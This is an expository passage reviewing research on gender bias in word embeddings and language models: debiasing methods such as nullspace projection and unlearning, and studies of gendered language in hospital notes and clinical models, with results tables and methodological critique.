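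Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found the same thing in real embeddings. They examined Bolukbasi and colleagues' treated word2vec embeddings and a version of GloVe trained to concentrate gender information in a single coordinate, which could then be dropped. From each, they took the 500 words that had been most female before treatment and the 500 that had been most male, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then had a program sort the words into two clusters using only their positions after treatment. The clusters matched the original gender of 92.5% of the words for word2vec and 85.6% for GloVe, compared with nearly 100% before treatment.

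They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified the original gender of 88.9% of the test words in the treated word2vec embeddings and 96.5% in the treated GloVe embeddings. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but its neighbours still included "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

Schröder and colleagues objected that the clusters in such tests may reflect topic and not gender. This matters less for someone building a classifier, because a topic that mostly women write about, or that appears mostly in texts about women, still works as a proxy for gender. However, the test uses the most strongly gendered words, so the figures would probably be lower for an ordinary vocabulary.

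### Repeated projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to directions that people would not think to specify. Its procedure, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the embeddings, removes the direction that the classifier used, and repeats both steps until a new linear classifier predicts gender no better than chance.

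In the example above, the second round would find the third number and set it to zero. "Nurse" and "engineer" would then both be (0.62, 0.62, 0), and no classifier could tell them apart. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so the loss is less drastic, but the method can still remove information about jobs as well as gender.

After 35 rounds of removing learned gender directions from GloVe word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling female-leaning words from male-leaning ones fell from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked ones, such as "woman" minus "man", lowered it only to 80.7%. A small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, still classified 85.0% of the words correctly after all 35 rounds.

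The team then tried the method on Bias in Bios. They left BERT as it was, removed up to 300 directions from its 768-number summary of each biography, and trained a linear classifier on what remained. In most rounds of such a procedure, a classifier could predict gender simply by recognizing the job, so they trained each one on a single occupation at a time. The table uses a kind of average that gives large gaps extra weight (the root mean square):

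| Representation | Accuracy | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2% to 80.1% | 20.3 to 12.4 |
| fastText | 78.1% to 73.0% | 18.4 to 8.9 |
| BERT | 80.9% to 75.2% | 18.4 to 9.5 |

For fastText and BERT, the gap fell by about half and accuracy fell by 5 or 6 points. Accuracy may fall further when the label is closely tied to the group. In a test on tweets, the researchers varied how strongly positive sentiment correlated with the writer's race, which they inferred from dialect. INLP lowered accuracy by 1 point when the two were unrelated and by 17 points when 80% of the positive tweets came from one group.

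Later methods find the directions differently. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one well-chosen projection keeps linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changes the rest of the embeddings less. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses neural networks instead of linear classifiers to catch signals that INLP misses.

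Erasure can also fail to help. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026), whose models include Llama 3.1, uses people's written profiles in place of gender labels. In one set of results, the gender gap in true-positive rates rose by 0.5 to 1.5 points on three question-and-answer sites and fell by 1.7 points on a fourth.

### Treating the model before fine-tuning

INLP changes the numbers that go into the final layer. Most other treatments are applied before fine-tuning, which can then undo them. Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) tested three of these treatments on large versions of BERT and ALBERT in *How Far Can It Go?*. One trains the model on general text and copies of it with the gendered words swapped. Context-debias retrains the model so that the embeddings of words such as "nurse" lie at right angles to those of gendered words. Sent-debias subtracts a gender direction from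 the embedding of each sentence.

The researchers measured each treated model in three ways, then fine-tuned it to recognize 14 occupations from Bias in Bios, the seven most female and the seven most male. These are the results for BERT:

| Treatment | SEAT effect size | Fill-in-the-blank score | Probe accuracy | Gap, original biographies | Gap, swapped copies added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | 1.30 | 78% | 13.5 | 12.2 |
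| Swapped general text | 1.15 | 0.41 | 75% | 13.2 | 11.6 |
| Context-debias | 0.26 | 1.65 | 62% | 14.0 | 12.2 |
| Sent-debias | 1.68 | 0.51 | 76% | 13.2 | 12.1 |

The probe predicted whether a word such as "nurse" or "carpenter" was stereotypically female or male, so 50% accuracy would mean no gender information. Context-debias appears to succeed on SEAT but fail on the fill-in-the-blank score, while the reverse is true of Sent-debias.

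Sent-debias greatly weakened the gender signal but did not remove it. The probe's predictions were on average 0.20 away from an even 0.5 before debiasing and 0.02 away afterward, but they were right almost as often. Fine-tuning can give a weak signal more weight, which is one way a classifier can relearn what a treatment seemed to have removed.

None of the treatments closed the gap by itself. Tokpo and colleagues conclude that editing the biographies helped more, and that combining both kinds of swapping helped most. But the differences are small, and the gaps varied by 2 or 3 points between test runs, so even the fall from 13.5 to 11.6 could be partly due to chance. Accuracy stayed at about 98% throughout.

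The team also swapped the gendered words in each test biography and measured how much the prediction changed. Sent-debias reduced this change from 0.051 to 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. Swapping "she" and "he" can therefore have almost no effect on a classifier's predictions even when a gap of 13 points remains, because women's and men's biographies differ in many other words.

Editing the data had a larger effect in a second task, detecting toxic comments. Adding swapped copies cut BERT's gap in false-positive rates from 11.8 points to 6.5, and to 3.8 in the model also trained on swapped general text. Accuracy fell by about 2 points for comments about men and less than 1 point for comments about women. Some combinations of methods reduced accuracy much more. With Context-debias and deleted words, accuracy on comments about women averaged 70%, down from 90%, and varied widely between runs.

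*The Birth of Bias* (2022) reports that changing the gender bias in the input embeddings of an LSTM, an older kind of language model, also changed the model's downstream bias. Gender information was concentrated in a small part of the embeddings, which presumably made it easier to change.

### Unlearning stereotypes in newer models

Arzaghi and colleagues lowered bias scores in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 by retraining the models with a form of unlearning. For each question with "women" and "men" as possible answers, the training makes the stereotyped answer less probable and the other more probable, and it penalizes any difference between their probabilities. A fourth term in the training objective keeps the model close to its original behaviour on neutral questions.

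The penalty on differences was essential. Without it, the probability that Gemma gave the stereotyped answer fell from 81% to 0%, which replaced one bias with its opposite. With it, the probability fell to 45%.

On its own, unlearning had reduced the classifier gaps for employment and income only slightly. Arzaghi and colleagues also combined it with swapping, in which they flipped the sex in each description of a person and adjusted related details. They tested each method on frozen models, with a simple classifier trained on the embeddings, and on fine-tuned ones. The table gives the equalized-odds gap for predicting employment:

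| Model | Untreated | Unlearning | Swapping | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, frozen | 0.268 | 0.258 | 0.262 | 0.167 |
| Gemma 2, frozen | 0.264 | 0.248 | 0.257 | 0.190 |
| Phi-3, frozen | 0.287 | 0.261 | 0.281 | 0.181 |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned | 0.275 | 0.265 | 0.275 | 0.255 |
| Gemma 2, fine-tuned | 0.258 | 0.244 | 0.256 | 0.244 |
| Phi-3, fine-tuned | 0.318 | 0.288 | 0.297 | 0.280 |

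Together, the two methods cut the gap by 28% to 38% in the frozen models, much more than either did alone, but by only 5% to 12% in the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning may have allowed the models to relearn some of the difference from the other details in the descriptions. The results for predicting income don't fit that explanation well, because there the combination cut the gap by 5% to 26% in the fine-tuned models, while its effect in the frozen models ranged from a 10% cut to a 7% increase.

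Unlearning had no significant effect on accuracy. On the small credit dataset, swapping reduced accuracy with the frozen Llama from 80.3% to 70.5%. These descriptions are short lists of facts that state the person's sex outright. Free text would be a harder test because it contains many proxies for sex.

### The methods compared

The accuracy figures below compare each method with its own untreated baseline. They come from different tasks and models, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

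| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting gendered words | Words on a list | Proxies such as "softball"; biased labels | Down 1 point with RoBERTa |
| Swapping gendered words | The influence of the listed words | Proxies; biased labels, which the copies repeat | Almost none on biographies; down 7 to 10 points on the small credit dataset with frozen models |
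| Rebalancing | Unequal numbers of women and men under each label | Differences between women's and men's texts within a job; biased labels; gender information in the model, which retraining can bring back into use | None with subsampling; down 1 point with oversampling |
| Removing one gender direction | Closeness to words such as "she" and "he" | Clusters of stereotyped words, which act as proxies; biased labels; associations relearned in fine-tuning | Almost none on biographies |
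| Repeated projection | Gender signals that a linear classifier can find | Non-linear signals, including proxies; biased labels; associations relearned if fine-tuning follows | Between 2 points up and 6 points down on biographies |
| Unlearning stereotypes | A preference for "women" or "men" as an answer | Proxies in the task corpus; biased labels; associations relearned in fine-tuning | No significant change |

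## Patient notes measured both ways

Minot and colleagues gave the same words two scores for gender bias, one from counts in hospital notes and one from BERT's embeddings, and looked for words on which the scores disagreed. They also deleted the words with the highest count-based scores and checked whether classifiers could still predict a patient's gender or diagnosis. The study appeared in *ACM Transactions on Computing for Healthcare* in 2022, a year after the preprint. Minot's doctoral dissertation, *Gauge against the machine* (2022), reports the same main results with more explanation and more cautious claims.

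### The notes

Most of the evidence comes from MIMIC-III, a database of 46,520 intensive care patients, 44% of them women. It holds more than two million documents, along with each patient's sex and diagnosis codes. The team used nursing notes, physicians' notes and discharge summaries. They left out types such as radiology reports, which are short and contain little about a patient's general health. They also deleted numbers and dates, because a high body weight, for example, is a clue that the patient is a man.

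A second collection, n2c2, has about 1,300 documents from a 2014 competition to remove identifying details from medical records. They are more uniform but lack gender labels, so the team added its own.

In MIMIC-III, about 47% of the distinct words appear in notes on both women and men, 31% only in notes on men, and 22% only in notes on women. Many of the words found in only one group are probably rare abbreviations and misspellings that would appear in both if there were more notes.

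### Ranking words in the notes

The team sorted the notes by the patient's sex, ranked the words in each group by frequency, and calculated how much each word contributed to the rank-turbulence divergence (RTD) between the groups. They set α to 1/3 after inspecting a plot. "Husband" is the 495th most common word in notes on women and the 5,114th in notes on men, so its contribution before normalising is

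4 × (0.1264 − 0.0580)^(3/4) ≈ 0.53

A word's rank for bias in the notes is its place in a list of the words sorted by contribution, from most to least gendered. "Cervical" contributes only 0.002 and ranks about 1,554th and 1,552nd.

Pronouns contributed most. The published ranking for MIMIC-III evidently leaves them out, since its first entries are "wife", "m", "f", "husband", "prostate" and "breast".

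Minot looked into why some of these words score so highly. "Husband" and "wife" often appear where a spouse has given the staff information or where a note describes the patient's home life. "Daughter" is more common in notes on women, apparently because daughters more often give information for their mothers. "Parathyroid", which also scores highly, probably refers to a gland disorder diagnosed in 3.3 women for every man. Men with the disorder more often have no symptoms, so intensive-care staff may be less likely to diagnose it in them. The score for such a word therefore reflects both how common a disease is and how often doctors diagnose it.

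### Ranking the same words in BERT

The team then scored the words from the notes using BERT as downloaded, before any fine-tuning:

1. Give BERT each word on its own and save its embedding. If BERT splits the word into pieces, average the pieces.
2. Average the embeddings of a cluster of female words, such as "she", "woman" and "Mrs", and do the same for a cluster of male words.
3. Calculate the cosine between each word and each of the two averages.
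4. Rank all the words by closeness to the female average, and again by closeness to the male average.
5. Apply RTD to these two rankings, as if they were the frequency rankings of two groups of notes.

Minot and colleagues used ranks partly because the size of a cosine in BERT is somewhat arbitrary. But RTD gives extra weight to words near the top of a ranking, which is a drawback here.

Common words rank highest in the notes, while the highest-ranked words in BERT are those that lie close to "she", "he" and similar words, whichever gender they lean towards. In BERT, the team found a large group of everyday words with a cosine of around 0.9 with the nearer of the two averages, and a large group of medical terms with a cosine of around 0.6. Most medical terms therefore start far down both rankings, and even a clear lean towards one gender adds little to their score.

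The results for n2c2 also raise doubts about what the BERT ranking measures:

| Word | Bias rank in BERT | Bias rank in n2c2 notes |
|---|---|---|
| mrs | 1 | 1,172.5 |
| mrs. | 2,860 | 16 |
| mr | 5 | 437 |
| mr. | 15,307 | 6 |
| male | 21,798 | 8 |
| linda | 10 | 3,681.5 |

Ranks ending in .5 come from ties. Adding a full stop to "mr" lowers its rank by more than 15,000 places, probably because BERT splits "mr." into a word and a punctuation mark, and the team averaged the two. "Male" ranks near the bottom of a vocabulary of about 27,000 words, even though it helps define the male cluster. A measure of gender bias should rank "male" as strongly gendered, so a low BERT rank for another word is weak evidence that the word is neutral in BERT.

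"Linda" shows an advantage of the BERT ranking. The name is presumably too rare in 1,300 documents to contribute much to a count, but BERT associates it with female words because of its training on general text. A classifier built on BERT could use the name as a clue to gender even though its count-based score is low.

### Where the rankings disagree

To find where the two lists of bias ranks disagree, the team applied RTD again, to the lists themselves, and called the result RTD². A word scores highly if it is near the top of one list and far down the other. The published order implies that they used a lower α for this step than for the notes, since with α = 1/3 "wife" would rank ahead of "grandmother" instead of far behind it.

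The table shows six of the words for MIMIC-III. The last two columns give each word's frequency rank in the two groups of notes:

| Word | Bias rank in BERT | Bias rank in notes | Frequency rank, women | Frequency rank, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grandmother | 4 | 3,571 | 6,090 | 7,643 |
| cervical | 7 | 18,374 | 1,554 | 1,551.5 |
| husband | 860 | 4 | 495 | 5,114 |
| f | 6,288 | 3 | 251 | 1,719 |
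| flomax | 10,891 | 11 | 17,520.5 | 4,095.5 |
| hypothyroidism | 17,831 | 12 | 1,239.5 | 2,920 |

The paper's text gives the rank of "grandmother" in the patient notes as 3,571, but its full list gives 3,517. The difference doesn't affect the argument.

The word "grandmother" always refers to a woman, but she is hardly ever the patient. Grandmothers appear in the family histories of both women and men, so the word is weak evidence of the patient's gender.

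Minot and colleagues attribute the disagreement over "cervical" to its two meanings, the neck and the cervix. The word's frequency ranks are almost equal in notes on women and men, although one might expect it to be more common in notes on women, which can use both meanings. This may be because men in intensive care have more neck injuries. If so, the two gender differences cancel out in the count, and a word with a strongly gendered meaning looks neutral. BERT received the word without a sentence around it, so it could not distinguish the two meanings either.

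The word "husband" is common in notes on women because most patients who have husbands are women. BERT's embedding of the word reflects its use in general text, where it also refers to a man and appears alongside "wife", "she" and "he".

In the notes, "f" abbreviates "female" in the line that introduces the patient. In general text, a lone "f" could be a school grade, a temperature scale or somebody's initial. BERT ranks "m" 244th, far above "f", and it is hard to think of a bias-related reason for the difference.

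**Flomax** is a brand-name drug for urinary problems. Minot and colleagues note that doctors prescribe it for conditions that are more common in men, such as chronic prostatitis and kidney stones. The brand name is probably rare in BERT's pretraining corpus.

**Hypothyroidism.** In MIMIC-III, women are 44% of patients but receive 67% of the recorded diagnoses of acquired hypothyroidism. The word's high rank in the notes fits the known difference in how common the condition is among women and men. Its low rank in BERT could mean that BERT never learned this difference, or that the method gives low scores to medical terms in general.

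In most of these cases, the two scores measure different things. The count shows whether a word helps to identify a patient's sex, while the BERT score is meant to show whether the word's general use is close to that of female or male words. "Grandmother" can therefore be highly gendered in general use but not help to identify a patient's sex, without either score being wrong.

### Agreement that may be a disagreement

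RTD measures how strongly a word is gendered but not in which direction, so RTD² cannot detect when a word leans male in one source and female in the other. "Wife" may be an example. It ranks 13th in BERT and first in the notes, so it is strongly gendered by both measures. In the notes it leans male, because it is far more common in notes on men (where it ranks 245th) than in notes on women (5,545th). It probably leans female in BERT.

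The same problem affects "husband", which is associated with women in the notes but could be associated with men in BERT. A signed score, such as the difference in PMI described earlier, would separate differences in how strongly a word is gendered from differences in which gender it is associated with.

The list also cannot show how often the two measures disagree, because the team built it to put the largest disagreements at the top, and any two rankings of many thousands of words will disagree on some. The paper does not report an overall correlation between the rankings. At least one word, "daughter", is strongly gendered by both measures, ranking first in BERT and 16th in the notes.

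### Predicting gender after deleting obvious words

The team's first classification experiment tested how well a program could predict a patient's gender from the notes. The result shows how much information about gender other classifiers could use. Minot calls this "potential bias" and describes it as a precursor to bias, not as evidence that anyone has been treated unfairly.

They first deleted about 20 obviously gendered words, such as pronouns and titles, from the n2c2 notes. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), where 0 means no better than chance. An epoch is one pass through the training notes. Clinical BERT is BERT with further training on MIMIC-III notes.

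| Test | BERT | Clinical BERT |
|---|---|---|
| All words, no fine-tuning | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| All words, one epoch | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Gendered words deleted, one epoch | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Gendered words deleted, ten epochs | 0.88 | 0.56 |

The first row comes from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each note the gender label of the notes with the most similar embeddings. Its score of 0.69 shows that BERT's embeddings grouped notes by gender before any training on the task.

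Deleting the words seemed to have removed all trace of gender after one epoch, but after ten epochs BERT had recovered most of its accuracy by using other clues. A developer who stopped after the first epoch would have wrongly concluded that the notes no longer revealed gender.

One epoch was very little training. The program adjusted the model once for every 48 documents, so a pass through all 1,300 would allow only about 27 adjustments. BERT could learn to use "she" and "he" in that time, but apparently needed longer to learn less obvious clues, which probably included words with high count-based scores in n2c2, such as "husband", "pap", "mammogram" and "prostate".

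### Trimming by divergence

The team's main method replaces the handmade list with one drawn from the notes:

1. Start at the top of the list of words ranked for bias in the notes.
2. Go down the list until the contributions add up to a chosen share of the total, such as 10%.
3. Replace every occurrence of those words with a space, in all the notes.
4. Train and test the classifiers on what remains.

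In MIMIC-III, 268 words account for the first 10% of the divergence. Later steps remove many more words for the same share, because each of those words contributes less. Most notes stay fairly stable in length with trimming up to about 30%, but heavier trimming makes many of them drastically shorter.

An invented note might read, "F with hypothyroidism and coronary disease, lives with husband. She denies chest pain." Trimming the 10% of words ranked most biased would leave roughly "with and disease, lives with. Denies chest pain." "Hypothyroidism" and "coronary" rank 12th and 18th for bias in the notes, so the method removes them along with "husband" and "she". It deletes any word that distinguishes the two groups of notes, whether the word is a pronoun or refers to a relative or a disease.

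The team deleted only single words. Minot explains that when a longer phrase is gendered, the score usually flags its words too. "Cervical cancer" may be an exception, because "cervical" has almost the same frequency rank in both groups of notes.

Before trimming, classifiers built on BERT and Clinical BERT predicted gender in MIMIC-III with an MCC above 0.9. Trimming the first 10% of the divergence cut the MCC to about 0.2. Further trimming had less effect until the team had removed nearly 80%, when it fell to about 0.

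These results show that a few hundred words carry most of the gender information that the classifier used. A different classifier might find more gender information in the remaining text. The paper doesn't give the number of epochs for this test, and in n2c2 the result was −0.06 or 0.88 depending on the number of epochs. Repeating the test with longer training would show whether 0.2 is close to the limit.

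The comparison also favours the count-based method, because that method picks the words that best separate notes on women from notes on men, and separating them is the classifier's task. Success on this task is a useful check that trimming works as intended, but weaker evidence that counts are the better measure of bias in general.

### Predicting diagnoses

To check whether trimming also removed information a hospital needs, Minot and colleagues trained Clinical BERT to predict each of the ten most common diagnoses in MIMIC-III. Before trimming, the MCC ranged from 0.67 for coronary atherosclerosis (narrowing of the heart's arteries) to 0.23 for urinary tract infection. These scores are modest, but the team wasn't trying to build the best possible classifiers.

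For six of the ten conditions, performance did not fall noticeably until the team had removed about 80% of the divergence. Among male patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, the MCC was 0.48 both before trimming and after the team removed the first 10%. At 70%, the heaviest level in the main comparison, most conditions lost between 5% and 40% of their original score.

Minot and colleagues explain this by noting that most of the deleted text, counting every occurrence of each word, consisted of everyday words such as pronouns, which matter little for a diagnosis. Repetition in the notes probably helped too. Notes on a patient with coronary disease may mention a stent, a bypass and chest pain, so a classifier can often identify the disease without the word "coronary".

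Urinary tract infection was the exception, and its classifier lost all its predictive power. It is also the only one of the ten conditions with more female than male patients (61% women). Minot and colleagues suggest that anatomical differences in how the infection presents might explain this loss, and add that this classifier was already the weakest.

Another possibility is that the classifier had been relying on the patient's sex. Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of notes with and without the infection, and women make up 61% of the first group and 44% of the second. A rule that calls every woman infected and every man healthy would have an MCC of 0.17, not far below the real classifier's 0.23. For coronary atherosclerosis, where 65% of the patients are men, the corresponding rule would score only 0.09, compared with 0.67 for the real classifier. Hiding sex would therefore harm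 the infection classifier's performance much more than the atherosclerosis classifier's. The MCC can't be used to decide whether a hospital should want its classifier to use sex in such a case, because that is a medical question.

The team also ran a simpler test on 123 conditions, using a classifier based on weighted word counts. After they trimmed half the divergence, the scores for most conditions changed little. The change in a condition's score was not clearly related to the share of its patients who were women, so trimming did not systematically worsen predictions for conditions more common in one sex.

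### Hidden gender and unequal errors

None of these tests measures whether trimming makes diagnoses fairer. The paper plots the MCC separately for women and men for each of the ten conditions, but it doesn't report the gap in true-positive rates or whether trimming narrowed it. Hiding gender doesn't guarantee equal errors, as the earlier example of chest pain and fatigue showed.

Trimming could widen a gap. If women with heart disease more often report a symptom that is rare in men, the word for that symptom would have a high divergence score. Deleting it would remove the clue needed for a classifier to detect the disease in those women. The average for all patients might barely change, because most patients have other symptoms.

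A high score also doesn't mean that a word reflects prejudice. "Hysterectomy" would score high because it almost always identifies a patient as female, but it names an operation. A dismissive adjective that doctors use slightly more often for women would score much lower, even though it might have more effect on how colleagues treat the patient. Minot acknowledges that the study doesn't assess real-world bias or its consequences. Finding out whether clinicians' wording reflects prejudice would require reading the words in context.

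### Choosing words before splitting the data

The team used all the notes to choose which words to delete, and only afterwards divided the notes into training and test sets, so the test notes and their gender labels influenced which words were removed. For example, if a rare drug name appeared in only three notes, all on women and all in the test set, it would be counted as a female word and deleted. In new notes from another year, different rare words would happen to reveal gender, and the team could not have identified them in advance.

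The effect is probably small for the first 268 words, many of which are common enough for their ranks to be reliable. It could be larger at the heavier levels, where the list includes thousands of rarer words. Choosing the words from the training notes alone would remove the problem. Keeping all of a patient's notes on the same side of the split would also help, since a classifier that had learned to recognize a patient's history could predict that patient's gender without using any general clues to gender.

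### The difference between BERT and the hospital

Minot and colleagues conclude that their count-based method picks out terms specific to a dataset, which a measure based on a language model can miss. The rank table supports this, since "flomax" and "hypothyroidism" are near the top of one list and far down the other. But it doesn't show that counting text is better than examining a model, because BERT had never been trained on these notes. The two lists differ in the kind of measure and in the kind of text behind it:

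| | General text | Hospital notes |
|---|---|---|
| Count-based score | Counts in BERT's pretraining corpus | Counts in MIMIC-III |
| Model-based score | BERT | A model trained only on MIMIC-III |

The study compares the top-right entry in this table with the bottom-left entry. Comparing the two entries in one column would show the effect of the kind of measure, and comparing the two in one row would show the effect of the text.

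Minot and colleagues recognize the problem. They chose BERT to show how far a general model can differ from medical text, and recommend that anyone applying the method use the model that the final system will contain. They also repeated the comparison with Clinical BERT, which comes close to the bottom right of the table, although it started out as an ordinary BERT:

| Word | Bias rank in notes | Bias rank in BERT | Bias rank in Clinical BERT |
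|---|---|---|---|
| wife | 1 | 13 | 3,588 |
| f | 3 | 6,288 | 2,166 |
| husband | 4 | 860 | 2,958 |
| prostate | 5 | 2,196 | 6,070 |
| flomax | 11 | 10,891 | 14,782 |
| hypothyroidism | 12 | 17,831 | 17,820 |

Training on the notes brought the rankings substantially closer together only for "f". The rankings moved further apart for "wife", "husband", "prostate" and "flomax", and hardly changed for "hypothyroidism". If unfamiliar text were the main cause of the disagreement, the training should have brought the rankings closer together overall.

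The cosine score probably fails to detect gender patterns that Clinical BERT learned from its training text. After one epoch of fine-tuning on n2c2, the model could predict gender with an MCC of 0.92, which would be hard to explain if it had not learned those patterns. By cosine score, the most gendered words in Clinical BERT are "is", "yells" and "looking", in that order. Minot and colleagues blame the hand-picked gender clusters, which contain everyday words and so rank other everyday words above medical ones.

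Embedding each word on its own adds to the problem. The team tried putting the words into template sentences but found that the embeddings changed too little to justify the extra step. Templates such as "This is a nurse" would not have helped much with "f". Real sentences from the notes might have helped, because "f" usually follows the patient's age in them.

### A cleaner comparison

A better test would use a model trained on only one body of text. Researchers could count words in that text and score the same words in the model. Any disagreement would then come from the measures or from what the model had failed to learn. A model trained from scratch on MIMIC-III would probably be weaker than BERT, but this test doesn't need a strong model.

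The two scores should also measure the same relationship. Counting the words near "she" and "he", instead of sorting the notes by patient, would make the corpus-level score much more comparable to the model-level one. For the model, a fill-in-the-blank test would be better than cosines. Both scores should keep their sign and include a margin of error, and the comparison should report the correlation across all words before listing the exceptions.

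Finding out which measure is more useful for removing bias also requires trying both. Minot and colleagues removed words according to the counts but never according to BERT's ranking, so they did not directly test their claim that the count-based method debiases the notes more strongly. A fair trial would delete the same amount of text under each ranking, and under a random choice of equally common words, then train every classifier until it stops improving. The random deletions would show how much of any loss in diagnostic accuracy comes from having less text.

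The outcome should include the errors that matter to patients. For each condition, researchers could measure true-positive and false-positive rates for women and men before and after trimming, ideally against diagnoses that don't depend on the doctor's notes. They would also need notes from outside intensive care. Minot points out that intensive-care notes may reflect fewer conversations with patients and contain less detail about their lives, and that hospitals differ in how they code diagnoses. A word list from one intensive-care unit might therefore miss gendered language in a family doctor's notes.

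Minot and colleagues deleted words because deletion is simple and prioritizes hiding gender over keeping sentences readable. They suggest replacing words as a next step. Soundararajan and Delany (2025) report in *GenWriter* that rewriting the gender cues in biographies cut an occupation classifier's gender bias by 89% for nurses and 62% for surgeons without reducing its accuracy. Rewriting a patient note is riskier, because changing a word can change the medical facts. With deletion, a doctor can read the list of deleted words, see that "coronary" is on it, and decide whether to put it back.

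## Other evidence from medicine

Minot and colleagues compared a count of hospital notes with a score from BERT. Most other medical studies measure only text or only a model, but some also check their results against the real rates of disease in women and men. The systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (2025) covers 16 studies that tested language models for gender bias, and 15 of them found it. These figures don't show how large the bias was or whether it would affect a patient.

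### Emotion and body words in hospital notes

Markowitz (2022), in *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine*, tested whether hospital staff write more about emotions and less about the body when the patient is a woman. He analyzed 1.85 million notes from MIMIC-III, the intensive-care database that Minot and colleagues also used. The program LIWC calculated the share of words in each note that appeared on each of its ready-made lists, such as those for emotions or parts of the body. A statistical model then adjusted for the patient, the hospital stay, the diagnosis, the writer and the patient's ethnicity.

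| Type of word | Notes on women | Notes on men |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | 2.15% | 2.13% |
| Negative emotion | 1.41% | 1.39% |
| Body | 1.86% | 1.90% |
| Impersonal pronouns, such as "it" | 0.71% | 0.70% |
| Reasoning, such as "perhaps" | 4.67% | 4.63% |

All five differences are tiny. They are statistically significant, but with 1.85 million notes, almost any difference would be. The average note has 271 words, so those on women contain about one extra negative-emotion word in every 18 notes and one fewer body word in every 9. Gender and ethnicity together explained less than 0.06% of the variation in any of these categories.

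Markowitz argues that we should expect small effects because everyday bias is usually subtle. But slight faults in the word lists could also produce effects this small, and the paper's own examples show some. LIWC counts "pain" as a negative emotion, although in intensive care it is usually a symptom. It counts "lead" as a reasoning word even in a report on an electrocardiogram, where a lead is one of the test's electrical recordings. Like other simple word counts, it also ignores negation, as in "denies pain". If women in the hospital had more pain, or reported it more often, their notes would look more emotional even if nobody had described the women as emotional.

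Other examples fit Markowitz's interpretation better, such as a note that describes a woman as extremely anxious and crying, though that note may still be accurate. Markowitz acknowledges that staff may be echoing how patients talk, but regards this as bias too, because doctors are supposed to write objectively. A better test would be to ask doctors to write notes about patients who are identical except for gender, and Markowitz recommends experiments of this kind.

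### What clinical models associate with women and men

In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) examined what a model learns from the same notes. They took SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, and trained it further on MIMIC-III. Before and after this training, they applied the fill-in-the-blank score described earlier, using templates based on real notes. One template introduces an 82-year-old with a history of heart disease and leaves a blank for "man" or "woman".

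The table gives the average score for male words minus the average for female words, so a positive number means that the topic leans male:

| Topic | Men among the patients | SciBERT | After training on the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 64.6% | −0.19 | 1.86 |
| Diabetes | 56.3% | −0.15 | 1.07 |
| Hypertension | 55.8% | −0.02 | 0.84 |
| "Do not resuscitate" orders | 51.9% | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| Heart disease | 58.7% | −0.13 | 0.62 |
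| Addiction | 57.4% | −0.11 | 0.54 |
| Mental illness | 48.4% | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| Painkillers | 56.9% | −0.83 | −0.18 |

SciBERT's scores differed significantly between men and women for two of the eight topics, and the retrained model's scores for seven (all but painkillers). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model absorbed the male majority in the notes. Retraining moved all eight scores towards men, but the scores don't closely match the patient numbers. With natural logarithms, the HIV score corresponds to a factor of about 6.4 in favour of men, while men with HIV outnumber women by only 1.8 to 1. Mental illness moved towards men even though most of those patients are women. The model seems to have learned a general lean towards men as well as the gender balance of each condition, much as OLMo 7B did with occupations.

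The score for hypertension is misleading for another reason. Hypertension is about equally common in women and men, but most of this hospital's intensive-care patients are men, so words for it appear in more men's notes. The model accurately reflects this association in the notes, even though it doesn't hold in the general population.

In *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories*, Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues (2021) proposed calling a bias "accurate" if it matches the medical evidence on who gets the disease, as when "breast cancer" lies closer to female words. They call a bias "conflicting" if it has no such support. An accurate bias can help a classifier recognize a disease, while a conflicting one makes recognition harder.

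They looked for both in two sets of embeddings trained partly on MIMIC-III: BioWordVec, which has one fixed embedding per word, and Clinical BERT. They used DirectBias, the average absolute cosine with a gender direction:

| Terms | BioWordVec | Clinical BERT |
|---|---|---|
| 221 mental disorders | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 15 sexually transmitted diseases | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 639 personality traits | 0.05 | 0.03 |

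Sogancioglu and colleagues conclude that BioWordVec is more biased than Clinical BERT. But BioWordVec uses 200 numbers per word and Clinical BERT uses 768, and cosines between random vectors are larger on average, ignoring sign, when the vectors have fewer numbers. Chance alone would give averages of about 0.056 for BioWordVec and 0.029 for Clinical BERT. Most of the scores are close to those values, and only BioWordVec's score for mental disorders clearly supports the conclusion.

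In the paper's table of individual diseases, depression leans male and antisocial personality disorder leans female, the reverse of the diagnosis rates. Yet the paper's discussion describes depression as closer to women. A mislabelled axis might explain the contradiction, since principal component analysis doesn't determine which end of the gender direction is female and researchers have to check this themselves. With the signs reversed, both disorders would match the medical evidence.

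### Gaps in predicting illness

Zhang and colleagues also measured classifier gaps. They froze their clinical model, combined its embeddings of the notes with each patient's age and severity scores, and trained classifiers for 57 tasks. These included predicting death in hospital and identifying conditions such as pneumonia and diabetes.

The true-positive rate differed significantly between women and men in 13 tasks. Chance would produce about three such gaps in 57 tests, so some of the 13 are probably real. Men had the higher rate in eight of them, but this is weak evidence that the classifiers favour men overall, because a split that small could easily be luck.

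False alarms showed a more consistent pattern. Among patients without a condition, the share wrongly flagged as having it differed between men and women in 20 tasks, and was higher for women in 16 of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that women in intensive care may have more complicated combinations of illnesses, which would make any single one harder to identify. They also note that the labels come from the hospital's billing codes, which may be biased.

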